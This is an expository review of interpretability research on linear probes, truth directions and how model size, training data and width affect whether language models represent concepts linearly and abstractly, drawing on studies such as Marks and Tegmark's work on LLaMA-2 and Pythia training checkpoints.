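# Whether larger language models represent concepts more linearly and abstractly

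## What linear and abstract representation mean

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers can often tell a property of the sentence, such as whether it is true or whether its tone is favourable, from just a weighted sum of those numbers. If a weighted sum is enough, the property has a linear representation. The representation is also abstract if the same weights work across many topics, wordings or languages. Several studies report that larger models represent properties more linearly and more abstractly.

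Marks and Tegmark (2023) first stated this idea clearly in *The Geometry of Truth*. They suggested that small models represent surface features of a text, such as the presence of the word "eighty", while large models linearly represent more general concepts, perhaps including truth. Medium-sized models may represent something in between, such as the close association of Beijing with China. Marks and Tegmark based this suggestion on three models from one family, Meta's LLaMA-2.

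Whether concepts become more linear and more general with size matters mostly for models that nobody has studied yet. A classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether a statement is true is most useful where people cannot check the model's answers themselves. That will often be in models stronger than the ones on which researchers develop such classifiers. If concepts do become more linear and more general with size, the classifiers should become more reliable as models improve. If the trend comes from the way researchers measured it, or holds for only a few concepts, then success on a 70-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about its successors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that each new model has a new representation space, and that findings from one model are not guaranteed to hold for the next.

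### Activations, directions and probes

The models discussed here are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer reads from a running activation, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. A model's width, or hidden dimension, is the number of entries in its residual-stream activation. The width is 4,096 in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 8,192 in the largest, so each of these activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

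Suppose one feeds a model many true statements and many false ones, and records the activation at the same layer each time, over the full stop. If the two groups of points lie apart, a direction along which they differ is a concept direction for truth. A linear probe turns that direction into a classifier. It multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products, and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on:

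s(x) = w·x + b, with the verdict "true" if s(x) > 0.

Two methods for choosing the weights w are common in the literature. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))), and adjusts w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-in-means method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean, needs no fitting. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

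The recipes can give different directions. If the direction for truth is not perpendicular to the direction for some unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature's interference. This improves the classification, but the weights no longer point along truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore keep μ⁺ − μ⁻ as their estimate of the truth direction and apply the tilt separately, using Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) as weights when the test data resemble the training data. Here Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. With unlimited data and equal spread in both classes, these weights point in the direction that logistic regression finds.

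A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold as well as its direction, and a threshold that works for one kind of text may work badly for another. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the classes in reverse.

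Researchers can also use a concept direction to steer a model, by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as h ← h + aV, where h is the activation at one layer, V is the direction and a is the steering strength. Researchers then check whether the output changes as expected.

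### Four things that "represents" can mean

The weakest claim is that a concept is decodable, meaning that some function of the activation, however complicated, recovers it. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, tests this. The probe's success alone is weak evidence that the model has computed the concept, because the activation may only preserve the words of the input, and a powerful enough classifier can infer the concept from those words.

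Linear decodability is a stricter condition, because a weighted sum of the network's activations must be enough to recover the concept. The test is a linear probe's score on held-out examples of the kind it trained on. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which the result depended on how the experimenters defined the concept. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the model's fourth layer. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine a piece's colour, but through a same-or-different rule that no weighted sum of the two can express. The difference between how much a nonlinear probe and a linear probe recover is a measure of linearity. *How Many Features Can a Language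 Model Store* (2026) treats storage and readout as separate assumptions and derives a gap between linear and nonlinear decoding, so this difference need not be zero even when a network stores every feature along a direction.

Neither test shows that the same direction represents the concept in different contexts. Neuroscientists describe a variable with that property as being in an "abstract format". In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, this means that a linear decoder generalises to task conditions left out of its training. Ordinary held-out testing includes every condition in both the training and the test set, so a decoder can score well by learning each condition separately. For language models the equivalent is transfer, such as training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on statements about which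 of two numbers is larger. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure abstraction more directly, as the cosine between the concept's directions in two contexts. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's output, and it can also pick up something correlated with its target. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly detect whether the text is about men. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes two common kinds. Patching tests whether restoring an activation at a chosen position affects the prediction, and steering tests whether modifying the activation can control the output. Strong steering can push the activation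 to values that no ordinary text produces, so successful steering is better evidence of influence on the output than of how the model normally works.

A model can use a representation that isn't abstract. For example, it could use one direction for the truth of geographical statements and a different one for arithmetic. A probe trained on either topic would then be accurate on that topic, and intervening along its direction would change the model's output, but the probe would transfer poorly to the other topic.

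### A probe that is perfect twice and fails on transfer

Marks and Tegmark explain failures of transfer with two features. One tracks truth in all statements. The other, close association, correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. Suppose a model of width two has activations with one entry for each feature, and association varies three times as strongly as truth.

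| Statement | Label | Truth entry | Association entry | Score, probe trained on plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −1 | −3 | −20 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | 1 | −3 | −16 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 | 3 | 16 |

On the plain statements, the difference-in-means direction is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). An activation's score is twice its truth entry plus six times its association entry, which perfectly separates true plain statements from false ones. On the negated statements, the direction is (2, −6), which also separates true from false perfectly. But the cosine between the two directions is (4 − 36)/40 = −0.8, and the probe fitted to the plain statements gets every negated statement wrong, with an AUROC of 0.

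The model did have a direction that works for both. Training on all four statements averages out association, so the difference in means becomes (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when a common direction exists, because the training data allowed the probe to rely on something more prominent.

If the strengths are exchanged, so that truth varies by 3 and association by 1, the directions become (6, 2) and (6, −2), and their cosine is 0.8. The probe trained on plain statements now gives true negated statements a score of 16 and false ones −16, which is the correct order. In this toy version, the claim about scale is that larger models look more like the second case. As the model grows, the general feature, truth, only has to become strong relative to the superficial one, association. No new feature has to appear.

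Real activations scatter around their averages, so errors rise gradually as the directions come apart. For a probe trained in one context and tested in another, Yang and colleagues derive the approximation

error ≈ Φ(−(‖u‖/2σ)·α),

where α is the cosine between the two directions, ‖u‖ the distance between the class averages in the new context, σ the scatter of the scores there, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes roughly Gaussian scores and a threshold placed midway between the new classes. With ‖u‖/2σ = 2, perfectly aligned directions give an error of about 2%, a cosine of 0.5 gives 16%, and perpendicular directions give 50%.

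If the cosine stays at 0.5 but the separation between the classes doubles relative to their scatter, so that ‖u‖/2σ = 4, the error falls from 16% to 2% even though the directions are no better aligned. A larger model can therefore show better transfer without being more abstract in the cosine sense. A study can distinguish better alignment from wider separation only if it reports the angle between the directions as well as the accuracy.

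### What "larger" can mean

Scale usually means parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. A model can gain parameters in several ways, such as greater width or depth, and each could affect a probe differently. A wider model gives a linear probe more weights to fit, which makes it easier for the probe to succeed without help from the model. Control tasks, which are probing tasks with random labels, check for this. Greater depth gives the model more steps in which to build general features out of superficial ones, and in the simplified networks that Yang and colleagues solve exactly, abstraction improves with depth. Something similar may happen across the layers of a single model. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for statements about cities and for their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular, and align only in later layers. A comparison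 between two models therefore also depends on which layer the experimenter picks in each.

"Larger" can also mean trained on more data, or more capable, meaning better at performing tasks. Capability is the sense that matters for forecasting, and it is only loosely tied to parameter count, since better data and further training as an assistant can make a smaller recent model stronger than a bigger old one.

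Released models rarely differ in only one of these factors. The LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters have widths of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 and depths of 32, 40 and 80 layers. All three were trained on about two trillion tokens of text, so the amount of data is fixed, but width, depth and capability rise together. Other comparisons vary more factors. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* covers five Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and one model each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all trained to follow instructions. Switching families changes the training text, the later training and the architecture. A trend across such a set shows that something about the larger models helps the probe, but attributing it to parameter count would require holding the other factors fixed.

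### The linear representation hypothesis and the days of the week

All this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) state it informally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. They found three versions of the hypothesis. In the subspace version, the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king" and all similar pairs lie along a common line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept, and in the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues proved that the three versions coincide under a suitable choice of geometry, and found supporting evidence in LLaMA-2-7B. Their proofs concern the model's final layer, but experiments tend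 to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

The hypothesis also has a strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but nothing refutes the weak form, since a defender can always reply that the failed feature is not one of those represented as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims rather than a single one. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should specify its model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether it concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. This is sensible for claims about scale, because a trend means little if the feature or the data change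 along with the model.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known counterexample to the strong form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional parts, and found that the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do the months. Because a circle needs two dimensions, no single direction can capture the cycle of days, but the feature is still linear in the looser sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space.

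High accuracy from a linear probe on a yes-or-no question does not show that the representation is one-dimensional. If a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a probe for "Monday or not" could be perfectly accurate without revealing the circle.

The weekday circle also shows that decoding a representation from a model doesn't establish how the model uses it. GPT-2 has the circle, yet it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "two days from Monday is", against 31 for Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues replaced the position on the circle at the word naming the day, and in early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. So the circle carries the starting day, but the models may not find the answer by moving around it. In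 *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary base-10 addition. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they transplanted the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the answer tended to become February.

Llama-3.1-8B may represent weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a ring, rather than as a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the model's activation around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, which hinted at a continuous scale of time. In the newer experiments, clock times also shifted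 the activation towards neighbouring days, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

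## How concept directions form during training

A language model's last step is linear at every size. The model multiplies its final activation u by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row of weights w for each token in the vocabulary. The product w·u is that token's logit, a raw score, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. For two candidate tokens a and b, leaving constant terms aside, this gives

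log(p_a / p_b) = (w_a − w_b)·u.

To make "Paris" more likely than "Rome", the model has to move the final activation along w_Paris − w_Rome. So if a concept shifts the odds between the same words in many contexts, it tends to appear in the last layer as movement in a fixed direction.

This argument doesn't cover truth, which doesn't make any particular word more likely and which probes can already detect in the middle layers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more general proof by Jiang and colleagues. According to the proof, training encourages linear representations if the data meet a condition on word frequencies, and if they don't, a bias of gradient descent has a similar effect. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which is the penalty for giving a low probability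 to the actual next word. The proof doesn't explain why some concepts become linear and others don't, and model size plays no part in it.

### A one-layer model that separates true from false

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) traces from start to finish how a truth direction forms during training in a very small transformer. It starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat.

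Their training sequences have four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Suppose a model has memorised the correct attribute g(x) of every subject. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do for y′ is to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes, and to spread the rest evenly. If it instead uses the first pair to work out whether the sequence is true, it can be certain of y′ in true sequences and spread its guesses evenly in false ones. Its average loss is then (1 − ρ) log |A|. With many attributes, the difference between the two losses approaches

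H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

For a model of any size that has memorised the facts, tracking truth lowers the loss by 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999.

In the simplest version of the network, each token has its own entry e in the activation and a separate output entry u that raises the token's logit. The only trainable part is a matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the activations at later positions. After training, W has approximately this structure, with all coefficients positive:

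W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

"France" lowers the output for France and raises the output for Paris, while "Paris" raises the output for France and lowers the output for Paris. The contributions therefore cancel in "France Paris", completely if the coefficients are equal. Nothing cancels in "France Tokyo", so the squared length of its summed contributions is larger than that of "France Paris" by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

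No linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones yet. Each activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute, so the activations for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" add up to the same total as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". A linear probe scores each activation with a weighted sum, so the two true pairs have the same combined score as the two false pairs, and no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below.

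Layer normalisation, a standard transformer step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, makes true and false pairs linearly separable. Suppose all four coefficients equal 2. At the attribute token, the activation has length √2 after a true pair and √6 after a false one. The entry that marks the token's position is 1 in both cases. Rescaling the activation to length 1 changes this entry to 0.71 for true pairs and 0.41 for false ones, so a threshold between these values classifies every pair correctly.

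The same rescaling improves the prediction of y′. After a true pair, the activation has a smaller norm, so normalisation scales up the logits and the model assigns a higher probability to g(x′). After a false pair, the logits for g(x) and g(x′) are equal, and the model spreads its probability more widely.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that three large steps of gradient descent produce this structure in a version without position entries:

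1. The first step, on predicting y from x, makes each subject raise the output for its attribute. This is memorisation.
2. The second step, on the same task, makes each subject lower its own entry. Because of normalisation, the logit depends on the answer's share of the activation's total length, so shrinking the other entries helps.
3. The third step, on predicting y′, deals with what the first subject left behind, which dilutes the prediction for the second. In true sequences y always accompanies its own subject, so gradient descent teaches y to cancel those leftovers.

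The proof holds even for ρ = 1, when the training data contains no false sequences. In this simplest network, the truth direction therefore forms without co-occurring falsehoods, as a by-product of removing leftovers from memorisation. If the network can also learn which tokens to attend to, training on only true sequences teaches it to ignore the first pair and no truth direction forms, but one does form when one sequence in a thousand is false.

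### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model of width 256 on 512 subjects, with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true sequences, and it assigned that attribute just as high a probability in false ones. The truth of the sequence became linearly readable quite abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the memorised attribute after a false pair.

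The separation between true and false statements appeared later in training when falsehoods were rarer. It appeared in models with one, two and three layers and with various combinations of width and number of facts, except at width 32. A model in this setting needs some minimum capacity, but there is no sign that a truth direction requires a large model. Small transformers with two, five or nine layers, trained on English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, also memorised first and separated true from false later.

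Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same phases in a real language model using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which are copies of the model saved during training. Pythia is a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. Each test input contained four factual statements, of which the first three were either all true or all false. A linear probe classified those three together as true or false, rather than classifying a single statement.

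| Training step | Correct final word | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases here, with recall rising quickly and the other measures more slowly. The resemblance is weak, because the probe improves while the model is still learning the facts, and by step 10,000 both columns have covered more than half of their eventual rise. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. The probe scores are also noisy. The untrained model scored 0.383 rather than the expected 0.5, and the score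 fell from 0.835 to 0.783 and recovered within the last three checkpoints.

Layer normalisation creates the separation in the toy model, but Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that it does so in Pythia-6.9B, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their circuit as one way a truth direction can form, and probably not the only one.

The incentive could still be the same even if the mechanism differs, but there is only weak evidence that real text provides that incentive. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. By these figures, one mention's label provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's, compared with 0.08 bits in the toy data. The label is also an imperfect proxy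 for falsehood, because it marks events that an article presents as not having happened. In an accurate report that talks did not take place, the talks would be marked false.

Llama 3 8B's behaviour is better evidence. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual one, the model assigned the correct final word a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true sentences. So the model uses the truth of earlier statements to predict later ones, although it might have learned this from a more general tendency of texts to continue as they began.

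Pythia-6.9B's probe score rose from chance to 0.83 during training while its parameter count stayed fixed, so training alone can make concepts much easier to read with a linear probe. A small model and a large one can therefore have different probe scores because one is further along in learning the same facts.

### How often a model has to see a fact

Merullo and colleagues counted how often that learning had an opportunity to happen. They studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays, and asked whether a linear map could replace the model's own computation. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the musician's name in a middle layer and o the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. The linear approximation is

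o ≈ Ws + b,

where W and b come from averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples of the relation. Their main test was an intervention. They used the map to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and counted how often such edits succeeded. They call this success rate causality and treat a value above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity.

Across relations, causality correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations above a certain average co-occurrence count consistently had high causality, even at early checkpoints.

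| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

If these thresholds are right, model size should affect linearity only for relations of intermediate frequency. A relation whose pairs co-occur 2,500 times on average would be linear in OLMo-7B but probably not in OLMo-1B. At 50,000 co-occurrences it would be linear in both models, and at 20 probably in neither. Training the smaller model on more text could also close the gap. Four times as much text of the same kind would bring a relation from 1,000 co-occurrences to 4,000, so a sevenfold increase in parameters has about the same effect on linearity as a fourfold increase in data.

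Merullo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about size from three models. In the table, GPT-J and OLMo-7B are almost the same size, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of two. Their training text differed, and the counts for GPT-J come from whole documents, while those for OLMo come from the exact sequences used in training. So something other than parameter count can shift the threshold, or its estimate, by half as much (in ratio terms) as the step from one to seven billion parameters.

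The link with frequency is also only a correlation, because common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons. Still, Merullo and colleagues used measurements of linearity from OLMo-7B to predict the frequency of objects in held-out relations, and they were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Predictions based only on the model's output probabilities and accuracy were much less accurate.

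A model can recall a relation without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for the linear map was only 44%. The names of stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. Models can therefore get better at recalling rare facts without acquiring a linear map for each of them.

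### Width and the geometry of prediction

There is more direct evidence for an effect of size in the way activations line up with the unembedding. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. Xu's metric, Subspace PGA, concerns the distances between activations at one layer. It tests whether the pattern of distances matches the readout subspace, the directions through which the unembedding reads the activation, better than it matches random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The result is a z-score:

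z = (match with the readout subspace − average match with random subspaces) / standard deviation of the random matches.

A z near 0 means the readout directions are no better than random ones, and a negative z means they are worse. At their best layers, the models reached values between 9 and 24. In models of width 1,024 or less, the later layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even as the loss kept improving. Models of width 2,048 or more kept it throughout.

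Depth alone cannot explain the threshold. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but their widths are 1,024 and 2,048, so they fall on opposite sides of it. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in Pythia-410M, where learned features turned away from the unembedding during training at all but the deepest of the four layers examined.

It is harder to rule out that the small models lost their alignment because they had more training per parameter. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 per parameter for the 410-million-parameter model but only 43 for the largest. The small models lost their alignment gradually, so wider models might lose it too with longer training. Xu attributes the loss to a capacity trade-off, which is compatible with this.

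The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent, may also explain some of the differences between model sizes. In four runs described in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), changing only the learning rate of the unembedding changed the matrix's geometry and how well it fitted the activations. At a quarter of the normal rate, the unembedding lagged behind the activations. Activations from step 256 gave better predictions with the unembedding from step 512 than with the one from step 256. EleutherAI used lower learning rates for most of its larger Pythia models, so the comparison across sizes also varies the learning rate.

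Even if width does affect Subspace PGA, that would not show that concepts become harder to read in small models. Xu found that a few dominant directions had moved away from the readout and were masking the predictive structure, and that removing them restored the alignment. A linear probe can do much the same by giving those directions little weight. A middle layer may also hold predictive information in directions that later layers transform before the unembedding is applied. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by fitting a separate linear correction to each layer, while Subspace PGA compares every layer with the same final matrix.

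Xu's later work weakens the case for using distances at all. The revised preprint, retitled *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), makes a new argument, and its main text reports neither Subspace PGA nor the width threshold. In ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Xu changed the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the prediction several times as much, because small differences along these directions can determine which of several likely words, such as "cup" or "glass", the model predicts. The effect appeared in every model. Two activations can therefore be close together and still lead to different predictions.

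### More linear, but not necessarily more abstract

These findings explain growing linearity better than growing abstraction. If larger models need fewer examples to represent a relation linearly, more relations should become linear as models grow. But Merullo and colleagues fit a separate map for each relation, so their results don't show whether relations share any directions.

The prediction for truth depends on how falsehoods cluster. A single truth variable helps the model across subjects if, for example, an author who is wrong about geography is also more likely to be wrong about medicine. If errors cluster only within a subject, a separate truth variable for each subject lowers the loss just as much. The news data cannot settle this, because they show only that the false label clusters within articles. In the toy circuit, all facts share one truth direction, because a matching pair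 shortens the activation whatever the pair is about. Other relations would share it too if they used the same cancellation. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their English-language models on a single relation and left transfer between relations to later work, and the circuit's normalisation step did not appear in Pythia-6.9B.

If Xu's dominant directions happen to correlate with the label in a probe's training data, they could mislead the probe in narrow models, as close association did in the earlier example. Probes would then transfer better in wider models even if those models had not learned a more general concept. Xu did not measure concepts, so this is a conjecture. The rise in truth-probe transfer across the LLaMA-2 models therefore needs an explanation beyond frequency and co-occurrence. Greater depth is one candidate, given what Yang and colleagues found in simplified networks.

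### An experiment to separate size from data

Testing this would require models in which size and exposure vary independently. One could fix the depth at 24 layers, train models of width 512, 1,024 and 2,048 on the same text, and continue each run long enough for the narrow models to reach losses that the wide ones reach early. The text would include invented facts from several relations, with each fact repeated, for example, 250, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 times. In half of the runs, false statements would cluster across subjects, and in the other half only within them. Each width would also need runs at more than one learning rate.

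At each checkpoint, the experimenters would measure causality for every relation and the cosine between the truth directions of different relations. If size only reduces the number of exposures a model needs, the wide models should pass 0.9 causality after fewer repetitions, but their cosines should match those of the narrow models once both recall the facts equally well. If width itself produces abstraction, the wide models should still have higher cosines at equal recall. If the co-occurrence account is right about abstraction, clustering across subjects should raise the cosines at every width.

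Part of this is possible with existing models. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) compares Pythia-2.8B with Pythia-6.9B, which both have 32 layers but have widths of 2,560 and 4,096. It also compares three six-layer models, with ten training runs each. It measures the geometry of gradients, but the same pairs of models could be used to compare truth directions. Because the Pythia checkpoints are public, one could match a late checkpoint of the narrower model with an earlier checkpoint of the wider model that recalls the same share of facts, then compare the angles between truth directions within each model. This would not control how often each fact appears, but it would show whether the wider model is more abstract when both have learned the same amount.

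## Truth directions in small and large models

Marks and Tegmark tested their claim about size on very simple statements about facts the LLaMA-2 models had probably learned, so that differences between models would mainly reflect how they represent truth rather than how many facts they had learned. One dataset contains statements about which country a city is in ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"), and another contains English translations of Spanish words. Two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark also inserted "not" into the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

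If sentences ending in "China" were usually true, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "China". Marks and Tegmark therefore chose the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones.

Truth is harder to separate from plausibility, because true sentences also tend to be probable. Truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a sentence at r = 0.95 for the translations and 0.85 for the city statements. The correlation is negative for negated statements, at −0.89 for translations and −0.63 for cities. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to detect plausibility, using texts that make no factual claims and end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth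 most likely.

### Larger than, smaller than

Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to study. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto. The replacements had the most effect at the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark therefore studied activations at the full stop, in the deepest layer where replacing them still had this effect, which was layer 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

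They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and plotted the statements along the first two. When they plotted the two number datasets together, statements in the 7B model clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in both datasets, but in opposite directions, so true "larger than" statements fell on the same side as false "smaller than" ones. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a common direction in both datasets.

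Marks and Tegmark explain this in the same way as the failures of transfer to negated statements. One feature, f⁺, correlates with truth in both datasets. Another, f⁻, has a correlation with truth that changes sign between them, as close association does. True and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets if f⁺ is stronger, and in opposite directions if f⁻ is stronger. If both features vary strongly, the two directions are roughly perpendicular, as they are for city statements and their negations at layer 12 of the 13B model. For the number statements, a plausible f⁻ is whether the first number is larger, since that makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false.

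On this account, f⁻ dominates at 13B and f⁺ at 70B. But principal component analysis finds only the directions along which activations vary most. The 7B plot shows that truth is not among these directions in that model, but a linear probe could still find it along a direction with less variation. The evidence for a common direction at 70B also comes from one model and one pair of templates.

### Transfer between topics

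Probes give a more direct test. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or numbers, with or without the opposite statements, and tested them on all the other datasets. They used logistic regression, difference in means and contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

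Average accuracy on the other datasets was higher for the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three training methods. The number comparisons and the translations have different topics and templates, so a probe that had learned only about numbers should have failed.

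Probes trained on the plausibility dataset were also accurate on the translations, so this result doesn't show that the probe found a direction for truth rather than for plausible text. Negated translations are a stricter test because the plausible sentences are usually false, and probes trained on plausibility did worse than chance on such datasets. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer mainly on the negated translations. This fits the account of f⁺ and f⁻, with plausibility as the feature that cancels.

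The improvement with size varied by method. Difference-in-means probes transferred less well than the other two kinds in the 7B model but caught up in the larger models. One exception was in the 70B model, where difference-in-means probes trained on city statements and their negations did poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

### Changing the model's answers

A probe may transfer well along a direction that the model ignores, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations. They gave the model two labelled translations and a third without a label, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Call the average of this difference PD⁺ for true statements and PD⁻ for false ones. They then added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and measured the average again, as PD⁻\*. The normalised indirect effect is

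NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

A value of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if true statements average 0.6 and false ones −0.4, an intervention that raises the false average to 0.37 has an effect of 0.77. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the effect of the opposite change, from true to false. None of the directions below came from translations, so each had to carry over from another topic.

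| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
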